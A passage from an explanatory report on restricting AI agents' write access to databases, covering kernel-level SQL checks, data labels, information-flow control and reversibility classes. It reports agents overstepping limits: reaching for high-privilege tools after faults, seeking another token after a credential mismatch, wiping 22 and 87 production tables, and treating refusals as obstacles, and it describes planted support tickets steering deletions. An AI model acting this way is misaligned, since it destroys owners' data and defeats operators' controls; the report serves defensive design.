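All this depends on each job having its own database account. But people often give several MCP servers the same connection string, and PostgreSQL then applies the same permissions to all of them. MAP, the kernel-level check that Ma and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed for this situation.

The survey began with 10,862 MCP servers in two public collections. Of these, 272 used SQL databases, and the researchers could retrieve the code for 254. They found that 81.5 per cent of the 254 requested excessive permissions, and that 46 had working database passwords or complete connection strings in their code. The recommended account for one server was a superuser account, although the server only read three tables of metadata.

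MAP's three classes of operation form an order, READONLY < WRITE < ADMIN, and each server process has one of them as its ceiling. For a process *p* that sends a statement *m*, the rule is:

allow(*p*, *m*) if and only if C(*m*) ≤ P(*p*)

Here C(*m*) is the class of the statement and P(*p*) is the ceiling of the process. MAP classes a statement as ADMIN if it doesn't recognise the first word. MAP can only take permissions away, since the database's own grants and row rules still apply to whatever it lets through.

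Ma and colleagues got 123 of the 254 servers to run. The rest had incomplete code, missing dependencies or a need for outside services. The researchers gave each working server the lowest ceiling that covered the operations in its code, and the legitimate operations they tried continued to work. They then tested servers with excessive credentials. Of the 47 that asked for root or all privileges, 33 ran, and MAP blocked every injected command above their ceilings. The researchers also gave read-only access to 31 servers with passwords in their code, and MAP blocked every UPDATE and DROP TABLE from them, including some sent with a valid root password. The blocked commands did not appear in the database's audit logs, which confirms that they never reached the database.

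MAP added an average of 28 microseconds to each query, an increase of 4.4 per cent, but query time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 40 per cent. Median throughput fell from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. Most firms would hardly notice the delay on an agent's connection, since a language model takes far longer to write the SQL.

MAP's main limitation is that it uses little information about each statement. It can't distinguish a correct UPDATE from a wrong one, and its classes are coarser than PostgreSQL's privileges. For example, 22 of the servers with excessive credentials used only SELECT and INSERT, but they received the WRITE ceiling, which would also let them delete every row in the database. MAP misclassifies some statements because it reads only the first keyword. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one message, so a SELECT followed by a semicolon and a DROP would count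 as a read. A read that begins with WITH, as many longer queries do, would count as administration.

The design also assumes that the MCP server and the database run on the same host, which isn't true for a firm that rents its database from a hosting platform. Connections to such a database are usually encrypted, and the server's database library normally encrypts the SQL before the kernel sends it. MAP couldn't read that SQL, and it lets through any message it can't decode. The PostgreSQL tests used only the simplest message format, and many database libraries use another for statements with parameters. MAP is a useful second barrier on a machine where several local servers share an account, but separate roles do the same job more precisely where the operator can create them.

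### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An operator may want to leave a powerful tool available for emergencies and trust the agent to use a weaker one for ordinary work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers wrote 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, coding and healthcare. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Calls to low-privilege tools could return a temporary fault, such as a connection error, and the agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted the tasks in which the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the low-privilege ones.

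Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. On the database tasks, the rate ranged from 1.2 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 67.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test, so the individual rates matter less than the circumstances in which agents chose high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two.

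The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it hit a credential mismatch and looked for another token. Yang and colleagues simulated temporary faults, not refusals, so their figures don't show how often an agent would do this after a "permission denied" error. But a narrow role will produce refusals, and an operator has to assume that some agents will respond by trying whatever else is available. A narrow role therefore gives little protection if the owner's password is still in a file the agent can read.

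Training reduced the unnecessary use of powerful tools only when it dealt with privileges directly. An existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped less once those tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues then trained models to keep trying low-privilege tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent of tasks.

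Removing the choice works better. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tool that its current step requires. An agent adding up a cost, for example, would have a calculator but no way to send email. In the clean-up job, the agent would have no general SQL tool with write access to fall back on when the procedure rejects a customer.

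### Models as gatekeepers

Another proposal is to show a model the access rules and let it decide which requests to allow. Unlike PostgreSQL, a model can understand a policy written in ordinary English and consider the purpose of a request. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, October 2025) tested how well models apply precise rules. It added PostgreSQL permissions to two large collections of questions about databases, with four roles per database ranging from full read access to almost none. The model had to write the SQL if the role was allowed to see the answer, and refuse otherwise.

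Checking the SQL in a separate step usually made refusals more reliable. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the query and a second call to the same model checked it against the policy, the checker wrongly allowed 5.5 per cent of queries with short policies and 33 per cent with long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters of GRANT statements. For a Mistral model trained for the task, the rate rose from 8 to 40 per cent, but the 40 per cent figure may be unreliable because a summary score in the same table row is higher than both of the numbers it should average. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the forbidden SQL.

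These were small or inexpensive models, old by the standards of late 2026, and the test covered only reading. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but ordinary software still does this job better. Klisura and colleagues graded the models against correct answers from a deterministic program, which compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. PostgreSQL makes the same comparison for every query, however long the list of grants. If a rule is precise enough to write as a grant, asking a model to apply it only adds a source of error.

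### Where enforcement should sit

A database role that the agent can't alter should limit what the agent can change. The database receives the final SQL and can test each row it affects, and the role's permissions stay the same even if the agent misreads an instruction or an MCP server is compromised. When the operator can't give each server its own account, a check in the operating system can provide part of this protection.

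Database permissions can't account for what the employee asked the agent to do. They will let the agent delete 60,000 customers when the employee meant 9,000, and preventing the other 51,000 deletions requires a check that uses the employee's request. Checks by a model or by the MCP server are therefore worth having, provided they can refuse a request but can't add to the role's permissions. If such a check fails at the illustrative firm, the agent may delete 60,000 customers and their notes, but it still can't delete the invoices or web sessions.

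## Labelling data and attaching write rules to the labels

The agent's role can delete the records of 60,000 customers, but the illustrative firm must keep the records of 4,000 of them for a court case. A data-class label on each row can identify those 4,000 customers, whereas a login date can't. Many firms already label their data with grades such as "public", "internal" and "confidential", which rank the harm a leak would do. These grades don't measure the harm a deletion would do by leaving records incomplete and keeping people from using data they need.

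### Three ratings instead of one

NIST, the US standards agency, has government agencies rate their information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability under its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199; Ross and Swanson, 2004). For each, agencies estimate whether the harm from a loss would be low, moderate or high. Integrity covers "improper information modification or destruction", so a wrongful deletion counts as a loss of integrity.

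Applied to the illustrative firm, with a public land register for comparison, the ratings might be:

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public land register | Low | High | High |
| Web sessions | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Staff notes | High | Moderate | Low |
| Invoices | Moderate | High | Moderate |

Anyone may read the land register, so grading data by secrecy would put it in the lowest class, even though losing it would leave people unable to prove what they own. The web sessions would rank higher because they show which pages a person looked at, but the firm could lose all 12,000,000 of them without much trouble.

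An agency that keeps only the overall rating loses this distinction again. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains that the highest of the three ratings becomes the risk level for the whole system. The staff notes and the invoices would both be rated high, the notes because they are private and the invoices because they must stay intact. A rule for agents therefore needs the separate ratings.

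### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

Military researchers met this problem in the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results of a mathematical model of computer security, which became the standard model for protecting secrets. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces it to two rules. If λ is the secrecy label of a program *s* or a data object *o*, then:

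- *s* may read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*)
- *s* may write *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*)

The rule on writing is meant to stop a program that handles secret data from copying them into a public file, which hidden code in the program might otherwise do. Writing to a higher level leaks nothing, so the model permits it. Destroying an object counts as writing, so, as Sandhu points out, an unclassified program may destroy secret data, "perhaps accidentally". Under these rules, an agent cleared only for public data couldn't read the firm's customer records but could delete them. Some systems prevent this by letting a program write only at its own level, but the agent could still delete public data such as the land register.

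MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, dealt with the missing half. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single security level could make it readable by everyone and changeable by almost nobody. Biba therefore gave data a second label, for integrity, set by the damage that improper changes could do. If ω is the integrity label, the strictest version of his policy has these rules:

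- *s* may read *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*)
- *s* may write *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*)

The write rule protects the route database from untrusted programs. The read rule protects it from a trusted program that has read false information, and this rule is the basis of the current methods for agents that read untrusted text.

Sandhu shows that one label can't serve for both secrecy and integrity, because a program could then read and write only data at exactly its own level. Two independent labels avoid this restriction, and the number of combinations in use can stay small. Steven Lipner's design for commercial data processing, which Sandhu describes, allows 192 combinations and uses nine.

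### A small label scheme for writes

Levels such as "high integrity" are still too vague for a clean-up job, because they don't settle whether the agent may delete a customer who left three years ago. That depends on facts the firm can record, and four of them cover most cases:

- **Origin:** whether the data are original, or derived from other data that the firm still has.
- **Owner:** the person or team who can decide about them.
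- **Duty to keep:** a legal hold, which forbids deletion while a dispute is open, or the date on which a retention period ends.
- **Recovery:** how the firm would get the data back, if it could.

The firm then assigns a decision to each combination by applying the first line in the following list that fits. A hold comes first, so it outranks everything else.

| Label on the row | Response to a DELETE | Illustrative case |
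|---|---|---|
| Legal hold, or retention period still running | Refuse | The 4,000 customers in the court case |
| Derived, and the source data still exist | Allow | Monthly visit counts calculated from web sessions |
| Original, and a saved copy would restore it | Save a copy, then allow | A customer who left three years ago |
| Original, and no copy would restore it | Ask the owner | A customer whose deletion also closes an account at a payment company |

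An UPDATE needs the same treatment, since overwriting an original value destroys it. Saved copies need their own expiry date, because keeping one in an archive forever would leave a customer's request to erase their data unfulfilled.

### Enforcing the labels

The firm can enforce the hold inside the database by adding a hold column to the customers table and a restrictive row-level policy that blocks the agent from deleting a row unless its hold is off. PostgreSQL then requires a row to meet both this policy and the 24-month rule, so the number of customers the agent can delete falls from 60,000 to 56,000.

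A grant on the whole table couldn't do this. Biba observed that enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy, because a mechanism that controls access to an entire file can't apply a rule about parts of it. Biba's integrity policy was also mandatory, meaning that programs inside the system couldn't change an object's label. Likewise, the agent's role gets no UPDATE permission on the hold column, so the agent can't change that label.

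Procedures that run with the table owner's rights bypass row rules, so the firm has to repeat the hold condition inside each one. Cascading deletions bypass them too, so deleting a customer also deletes the customer's notes, even those on hold. If lawyers need one of the 168,000 notes attached to the 56,000 deletable customers in this example, the firm has to put a hold on the customer as well as the note.

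A row rule can only permit or refuse a deletion. The firm can add a trigger that copies each row to an archive before it is deleted. It can also give the agent a procedure that records a deletion request and deletes the row only after the owner agrees.

Attaching write rules to data labels is a form of attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to properties of the requester, the data and the circumstances instead of listing accounts and tables. For example, a rule might permit a deletion if the agent's job is clean-up, the row has no hold and its retention date has passed. The same rule will cover next year's customers, provided somebody has filled in their labels.

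*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents. Its system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and searchable document collection. It records the path of calls between them and checks it against rules for when to block an action, allow it or ask the user. In tests, SEAgent stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an agent without protection. Its labels cover whole tools and collections, so it could require approval for every use of a delete tool, but it would need labels on the database rows to recognise the 4,000 customers on hold.

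### How labels go wrong

A check that follows labels exactly will also follow wrong ones. New data is a common cause of wrong labels. A DELETE removes a whole row, so the row's label has to be strict enough for every column in it. Suppose a developer adds a column for customers' signed consent, which the firm must keep for six years. Rows labelled deletable last year stay deletable until somebody changes their labels. The firm can catch this by having its release process reject any new table or column that has no label.

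A query result doesn't inherit the labels of the tables it came from. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 valuable customers. The stored list contains only customer numbers and has no sensitivity tag, so a marketing agent that isn't allowed to see incomes can retrieve it.

Their remedy is to store each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. A department gets the result only if it may read every sensitive column in the lineage. In simulations, memory that checked only the content leaked between departments in 18.8 to 25.5 per cent of cases. The lineage check stopped the leaks and preserved about 82 per cent of the reuse of stored results, but only when the lineage was at least 75 to 90 per cent complete, depending on the database. The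 software that extracts lineage from SQL has gaps in its coverage, including views (saved queries that behave like tables) and stored procedures.

Sangaraju and Vissa studied reading, but deletion needs lineage too. The "derived" label is safe only while the source exists. If the firm deletes old web sessions, the monthly visit counts calculated from them become the only record of those visits, and their label should change to "original". The firm therefore has to find out what it has derived from source rows before deleting them. Lineage is also needed for a spreadsheet exported for the court case, because it contains the 4,000 customers but not their hold.

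Labels also go out of date. A legal hold may begin months after somebody labelled the row, or stay in the database long after the case has ended. An end date works better than a yes-or-no label for retention periods, because the database can compare it with today's date. Nobody knows in advance when a court case will end, so the lawyers who open and close cases must be able to set and remove holds.

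### Letting a model write the labels

Labelling 600,000 staff notes by hand would take years, so a firm might ask a language model to do it. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on medical and office documents. The model labels each document, and a fixed program called the gate decides each request by comparing the requester's role and assigned patients with the document's label. The gate never reads the document or the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't change its decision.

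The researchers wrote labels by hand for 105 invented documents and tested each document with 24 requesters, for a total of 2,520 access decisions. With those labels, all of the gate's decisions matched the policy. They then had six models, in seven configurations, write the labels instead, and every configuration produced worse results. The models chose the right sensitivity class for 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of permitted readers for only 23 per cent. When a model labelled the same documents five times with the same instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes didn't solve the problem.

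The gap between the two kinds of label may exist because a document's text shows whether it concerns a diagnosis but may not mention who the clinic allows to read it. Legal holds pose a similar problem, since a model can notice that a staff note mentions a dispute but can't learn from the note whether the firm's lawyers still need it. The experiment concerned reading, so its percentages don't carry over to deletion, but the right label for deletion probably also depends on information outside the data.

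A model can still help with labelling if its mistakes can only make the rules stricter. The firm could let it place holds immediately but require a person to approve any label that makes data deletable. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to labels.

### Refusing by default

The same reasoning applies to data with no label. Thornton and colleagues' gate refuses any request it can't positively permit. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend treating a result as if it came from every sensitive column when software fails to work out the result's lineage. The equivalent for deletions is to refuse to delete any row that has no label.

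This rule causes the most trouble at the start. If the illustrative firm introduced it before labelling anything, the agent could not delete any customers. The firm could label the 60,000 stale customers first and leave the rest, which the agent should not delete anyway, unlabelled. Later, each new table would stop some job until somebody labelled it.

Refusing a deletion can also be wrong. Privacy laws may oblige a firm to delete personal data it no longer needs, and a default that blocks deletion would prevent this. Thornton and colleagues count both wrongly refused and wrongly permitted requests as errors. Because row rules skip rows silently, the firm should count the rows each job skipped and report the number to the data's owner.

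The most damaging response to these refusals is to label a whole table "disposable" so that the errors stop. Someone who is late with a job has a strong incentive to do this, and the agent can then make the writes that the labels were meant to prevent. Bulk label changes should therefore require the owner's approval.

### Labels that follow data through the agent

The write labels describe the data a command would change, but they don't record what led the agent to issue it. If a stranger's email persuaded the agent to delete the record of a customer who has no hold, the row rules will permit the deletion.

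Information-flow control addresses this by labelling what the agent reads and carrying the labels forward to what it does next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES. In its simplest form, every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything the agent makes from several pieces is trusted only if all of them are. The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far in the task, also has a label. Ordinary software outside the model checks each call to a tool that can do damage:

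allow the call if and only if label(context) = T and label(every argument) = T

This applies Biba's idea to the agent, which must not act on low-integrity information. An employee at the example firm might ask the agent to go through the week's support tickets and close the accounts of customers who want to leave.

1. The employee's request is trusted, so the context starts as T.
2. The agent opens a ticket in which somebody writes that customer 48213 has left and wants the account deleted. Anyone can send a ticket, so its label is U, and the context becomes U.
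3. The agent calls the delete tool with the number 48213. The tool requires T, so the software stops the call or passes it to a person.

Customer 48213 last logged in 30 months ago and has no hold, so the row rules alone would have allowed the deletion. The software doesn't check whether the ticket is genuine, so it would also stop a deletion that the real customer had requested.

FIDES can store the ticket in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. This keeps the context trusted, so the agent can still make deletions that are unrelated to tickets. A second model, which has no tools, can read the ticket and extract the customer number in a fixed format. But the number keeps its U label, so a deletion that uses it still fails the check.

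CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in the same year, separates the two kinds of text more strictly. As Girrens and Wang (2026) describe it in *SPA*, one model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't alter the program. A ticket therefore can't add a deletion the user didn't ask for, but it could still supply the wrong customer number to a deletion already in the program. To guard against this, CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks it against a rule for each tool.

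Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions. FIDES stopped every attack with its policy checks on. When the researchers turned the checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so labels only protect against attacks when a rule uses them.

### Keeping the labels between sessions

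An untrusted text may cause harm days after an agent reads it. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a false invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user refers to "the invoice we discussed yesterday". At the illustrative firm, one agent might summarise a ticket in a staff note that another agent reads during next month's clean-up. If the note lacks the ticket's U label, the second agent will treat the stranger's words as the firm's own.

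The newer systems store the labels with the data. SPA, which Girrens and Wang built, saves each result with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the result. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that run commands on a computer. It attaches labels to files, so a command that reads a file inherits the file's restrictions, even in a later conversation.

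Labelling rows in a database requires an extra column, which the software that writes each row should fill in. This works for notes an agent has written, but it works badly for notes in which employees have pasted customers' emails, because the text enters the database from a trusted account. The safest choice is to label all notes untrusted, although whenever the agent reads one, its context no longer counts as trusted.

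### Label creep

That loss is an example of label creep, in which more and more data end up with the strictest label until the labels no longer distinguish anything. Biba described it in 1977. In one version of his policy, a program's integrity level fell to that of the worst data it had read and never rose again. He warned that a program could lose the ability to modify objects it needed to change, with no remedy except restarting it. If data that the program changed also took on the program's lower level, everything in the system could end up at the lowest level.

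Language models make the problem worse because they process their whole context together. In ordinary software, an analyst can often trace which input affected which output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that with a model, a system currently has to assume that every input has affected the result. One untrusted ticket then makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted.

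Girrens and Wang found that SPA's label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks SPA completed without an attacker present from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. This was mainly because many legitimate tasks, such as closing accounts in response to tickets, require the agent to act on outside information.

One response is to plan around the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and the rules for each tool. An agent with this information could delete the unconfirmed sign-ups first and open the tickets afterwards. PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, FIDES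 needed up to 1.9 times as much human help as PRUDENTIA.

Endorsement is riskier for deletions than that figure suggests. Once a person endorses a ticket, the agent's context stays trusted, and the check will also allow deletions the ticket never mentioned. The researchers counted interventions in tasks without attackers and assumed a person would approve the calls, so the figure doesn't show how well people spot a bad ticket. For a delete tool, it would be safer to endorse only the customer number, after comparing it with the sender's account.

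Another approach is to track more precisely which files a command uses. FLOWSH records the files a command actually opens instead of treating every file it could access as used, and it holds back file changes until it has checked them. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox, which confines commands to listed files and network addresses. To give the same assurance, the sandbox would have needed 5.8 times as many approval requests per completed task on office work and 22.5 times as many on a set of command-line tasks. FLOWSH's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office work and 9.7 points lower on the command-line tasks.

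Labelling data more precisely inside the model remains a research problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each source contributed to an output, or removing one source to see whether the agent's action changes. If the agent would still delete customer 48213 without having read the ticket, the ticket probably wasn't the cause. The paper also considers digital signatures, which could justify looser labels for documents from a known author. A signature proves only where a document came from, so a signed document could still contain a request to delete the wrong customers.

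### When the instruction itself is trusted

FIDES, PRUDENTIA and SPA all treat the user's message as trusted. Costa and colleagues note that models can misread users' intentions even when all the data are trusted. SEAgent guards against malicious users, but Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out overeager agents. Biba's policies similarly dealt only with threats from outside a program. He left a program that was itself malicious "or, more likely, incorrect" to those who verify its code.

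The illustrative clean-up is an example of this gap. The employee's sentence, "clean up stale customer data", is trusted. The agent reads three columns of the customers table, which contain only numbers and dates written by the firm's software, so the agent's context stays trusted too. It decides that "stale" means no login for 24 months and deletes 56,000 customer records. None of them has a hold, and the trigger saves a copy of each.

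The employee meant 9,000 unconfirmed sign-ups, none of whom is on hold, so the other 47,000 deletions were a mistake. Those deletions passed every label check because the checks compare an action with the policy, not with what the employee meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what the user intended. The firm's policy was correct about every row, but the agent misread one word of a trusted request.

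## Restricting operations that cannot be undone

The harm from the 47,000 mistaken deletions depends on whether the illustrative firm can recover the records, so the same DELETE may be far more damaging at one firm than at another.

### What it takes to restore a record

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A version history or a copy from before the action records the earlier state in full.
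- Whoever acted can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may record every deleted row without giving anyone the right to restore it. At PocketOS, only Railway could restore the data, and no backup could undo the day the rental firms had spent without their bookings.

The illustrative firm's trigger saves a copy of each customer row the agent deletes. If the notes table has no trigger of its own, the 168,000 notes deleted along with the 56,000 customers are lost. If deleting a customer also closes an account at a payment company, restoring the row won't reopen the account.

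### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples here come from the illustrative firm.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Counting unconfirmed sign-ups | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Correcting a staff note after saving the old text | Act, then notify |
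| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a volume that only the hosting company can restore | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Deleting customers without a copy | Never without explicit authorisation |

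If an action has several effects, it takes the highest class among them. Creating a table is R2 because dropping it may leave something behind. In a test with SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application, dropping a table with automatically numbered rows left an empty internal table.

The classes don't measure harm. An email with the wrong greeting is R4 even though hardly anyone will mind, and an R2 action may do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

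### Why the tool's name isn't enough

A general SQL tool can count customers or drop their table, so the tool's name isn't enough to classify a call. Waghmare and Sufi's program first classifies each call by the worst the tool can do, then lowers the class only if the arguments match a narrow pattern in its rules. A call it doesn't recognise gets R4. A pattern that matched every statement beginning with SELECT would be too loose, because such a statement can still delete rows.

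An operator can also lower a DELETE to class R1 by arranging to save the rows first. Before each call, the program then needs confirmation that the copy exists. Without that confirmation, the call returns to its original class.

MCP has a simpler scheme. A server can attach hints that mark its tools as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that they deal with outside systems. Under the protocol, clients should not rely on hints from a server they don't trust. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and compared the results with their registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had a different class from the one in the registry. Twenty tools would have needed approval under the registry but not under the hints, and ten of those had a read-only hint although they were classed as irreversible in the registry. Another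 41 would have needed approval under the hints but not under the registry.

The registry is itself a draft that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, so those differences don't show which rating is right. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a class for 148. Only 75 of these matched the registry, and 67 were higher. The two sets of ratings disagreed most about R1, the restorable class, where the review confirmed only one of the registry's 31 tools. Since R1 lets an agent act without asking, it is safer for an operator to delete a test record, restore it and see what is missing than to accept that rating from a list.

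### A comparison that wiped 22 tables

A single argument can turn a harmless command into an irreversible one. Developers use Prisma, a software toolkit, to describe a database's structure in code and change it through migrations, which are files of commands that alter the tables step by step. Prisma's migrate diff command compares two descriptions of a structure and, according to its documentation, "outputs a description of the migration needed" to get from one to the other. This wording suggests that the command only reads.

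The command runs a folder of migrations in a second, temporary database to work out what structure they would produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that this "shadow" database is normally created and deleted automatically. Hosting services often don't allow that, so the user supplies the address of a spare database. Prisma empties that database before it starts.

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was working on a personal website with direct access to its live Supabase database. According to Antipov, the developer had allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from an outdated migrations folder. That folder had never included the tables for blog posts and API keys, so Prisma did not recreate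 them. The site also lost its user records, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about the tools it compared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Other developers have reported the same mistake on Railway's forum. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes a database left with no tables and an account with no automatic backups. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reported that Prisma had apparently dropped and recreated 37 production tables.

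### Why a list of forbidden commands missed it

Prisma already had a safeguard for agents. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) introduced a check that recognises common coding agents and asks for explicit confirmation if one tries to run migrate reset, which wipes a database. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to db push when it is run with the option that accepts data loss, and promised that an agent "can no longer opt into data loss without explicit user consent". Eleven days later, the agent wiped the website's database with a command that appears in neither announcement.

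A filter that searched the agent's command for dangerous verbs such as "drop", "delete", "reset" or "force" would have found none. Prisma generated the SQL that destroyed the tables.

A broader list of commands that need confirmation would also have worked. Antipov's report recommends confirmation before potentially destructive commands, including everything under "prisma migrate", but somebody would then have to approve every harmless comparison too. A check on the command's argument would be more precise, because it could reject the command unless the shadow database's address is on a list of disposable databases. The illustrative firm's narrow role would also have prevented the loss, because it owns nothing and so can't drop a table, whatever command is run.

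### Removing the operation

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose four similar classes and argue that better planning can't reduce the cost of undoing an action once an agent has taken it. Only a change to the tools can. They measure a task's flexibility by the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly reversible:

ρ(*T*) = (number of such tools) / (number of tools available for task *T*)

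If an agent has tools to search, count, delete and send email, then ρ, the share of its tools that do nothing irreversible, is 2/4. Replacing the delete tool with a reversible one raises ρ to 3/4. The ratio is a crude guide because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how many rows one call can affect, but it does draw attention to the tools.

The most thorough change is to leave the dangerous operation out. According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), Prisma 8, a redesign of the toolkit, has no reset command. It also has no shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two versions of the contract, a file that describes the database's structure. The comparison doesn't connect to any database, so nobody can supply the wrong address.

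Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database showing which version of the contract the database matches. Every migration specifies its starting version and won't run on a database with a different one. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string. But if staging and production are at the same version, the marker can't distinguish them.

This account comes from the vendor and was published two days after the July incident. Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, acknowledges in *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (2026) that Prisma pays its staff from its hosted products and that its priorities will lean towards its financial interests. Prisma 8 lacks some features of its predecessor, and Prisma still describes it as a release candidate (a version close to final release).

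Madden also concedes that "no tool can physically stop" a process with the database credentials from opening a raw connection and running any command. Removing the reset command from Prisma therefore doesn't prevent an agent from running DROP directly in PostgreSQL. An operation is blocked only when no credential the agent can reach permits it.

Removing an operation from an agent also prevents every legitimate use of it. If the example firm revokes the agent's DELETE permission without providing a substitute, an employee has to remove the 9,000 sign-ups.

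### Refusing or delaying it

If the operation has to exist, the system can refuse it to agents and still allow it for staff. But an agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle to get around. Madden points out that the error messages in older tools named the option that would override the warning. In one case, an agent that had to change a single field in a database's structure dropped 87 tables. Its settings pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. A refusal should therefore suggest a safe next step, and overriding it should require a credential the agent doesn't have.

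With a delay, the system accepts the request but carries it out later. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours for restoring a volume. A delay takes up storage and is unsuitable for data that has to be deleted immediately. It also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers' software stopped working. But if the clean-up job deleted a customer who last logged in two years ago, nobody might notice until that person came back, so 48 hours would be too short.

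### Saving the earlier state first

The system can also save what an operation is about to destroy. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build this into every tool that writes. CoAgent coordinates several agents working on the same system, and it sometimes has to undo one agent's change because another's should have come first. Its tools have three parts:

1. **Prepare** saves everything needed to reverse the change. Before a command that drops a database, this means a copy of its structure and rows.
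2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state from the saved copy.

The order matters because deleting the database also deletes the information needed to reverse the deletion. For the clean-up job, the prepare step would copy the chosen customers and their notes. The reverse step would insert the customers before the notes, because each note's foreign key must refer to an existing customer.

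Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model could build such tools as they were needed. Over 71 tasks, it produced 12 tools for making changes, and all 12 had a working reverse step. The tasks involved Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, where reversing a change can be as simple as restoring the previous number of copies of a program. Restoring deleted database rows that have links to other tables is harder. Some tools, such as those that send email or make payments, can't have a reverse step. CoAgent marks these as unrecoverable and holds them back until every agent earlier in its order has finished.

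CoAgent deletes the saved copies when the agent's session commits, because it uses them only to settle conflicts while agents are working. The example firm would need to keep its copies for weeks, somewhere the agent can't delete them. These copies take up space and contain personal data, and copying a large table slows the job down.

Restoring the old state can also destroy work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row. Dropping the table returned the database to its original state but erased the new row. Another test used a safer method, which restored an old value only if the value the agent had written was still there. This method restored the row the agent had changed without affecting somebody else's change to a different row. If somebody had since changed the same row, it did nothing,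 and a person would have to decide which value to keep. The tests included only two examples of each situation, and none involved two people writing at the same moment.

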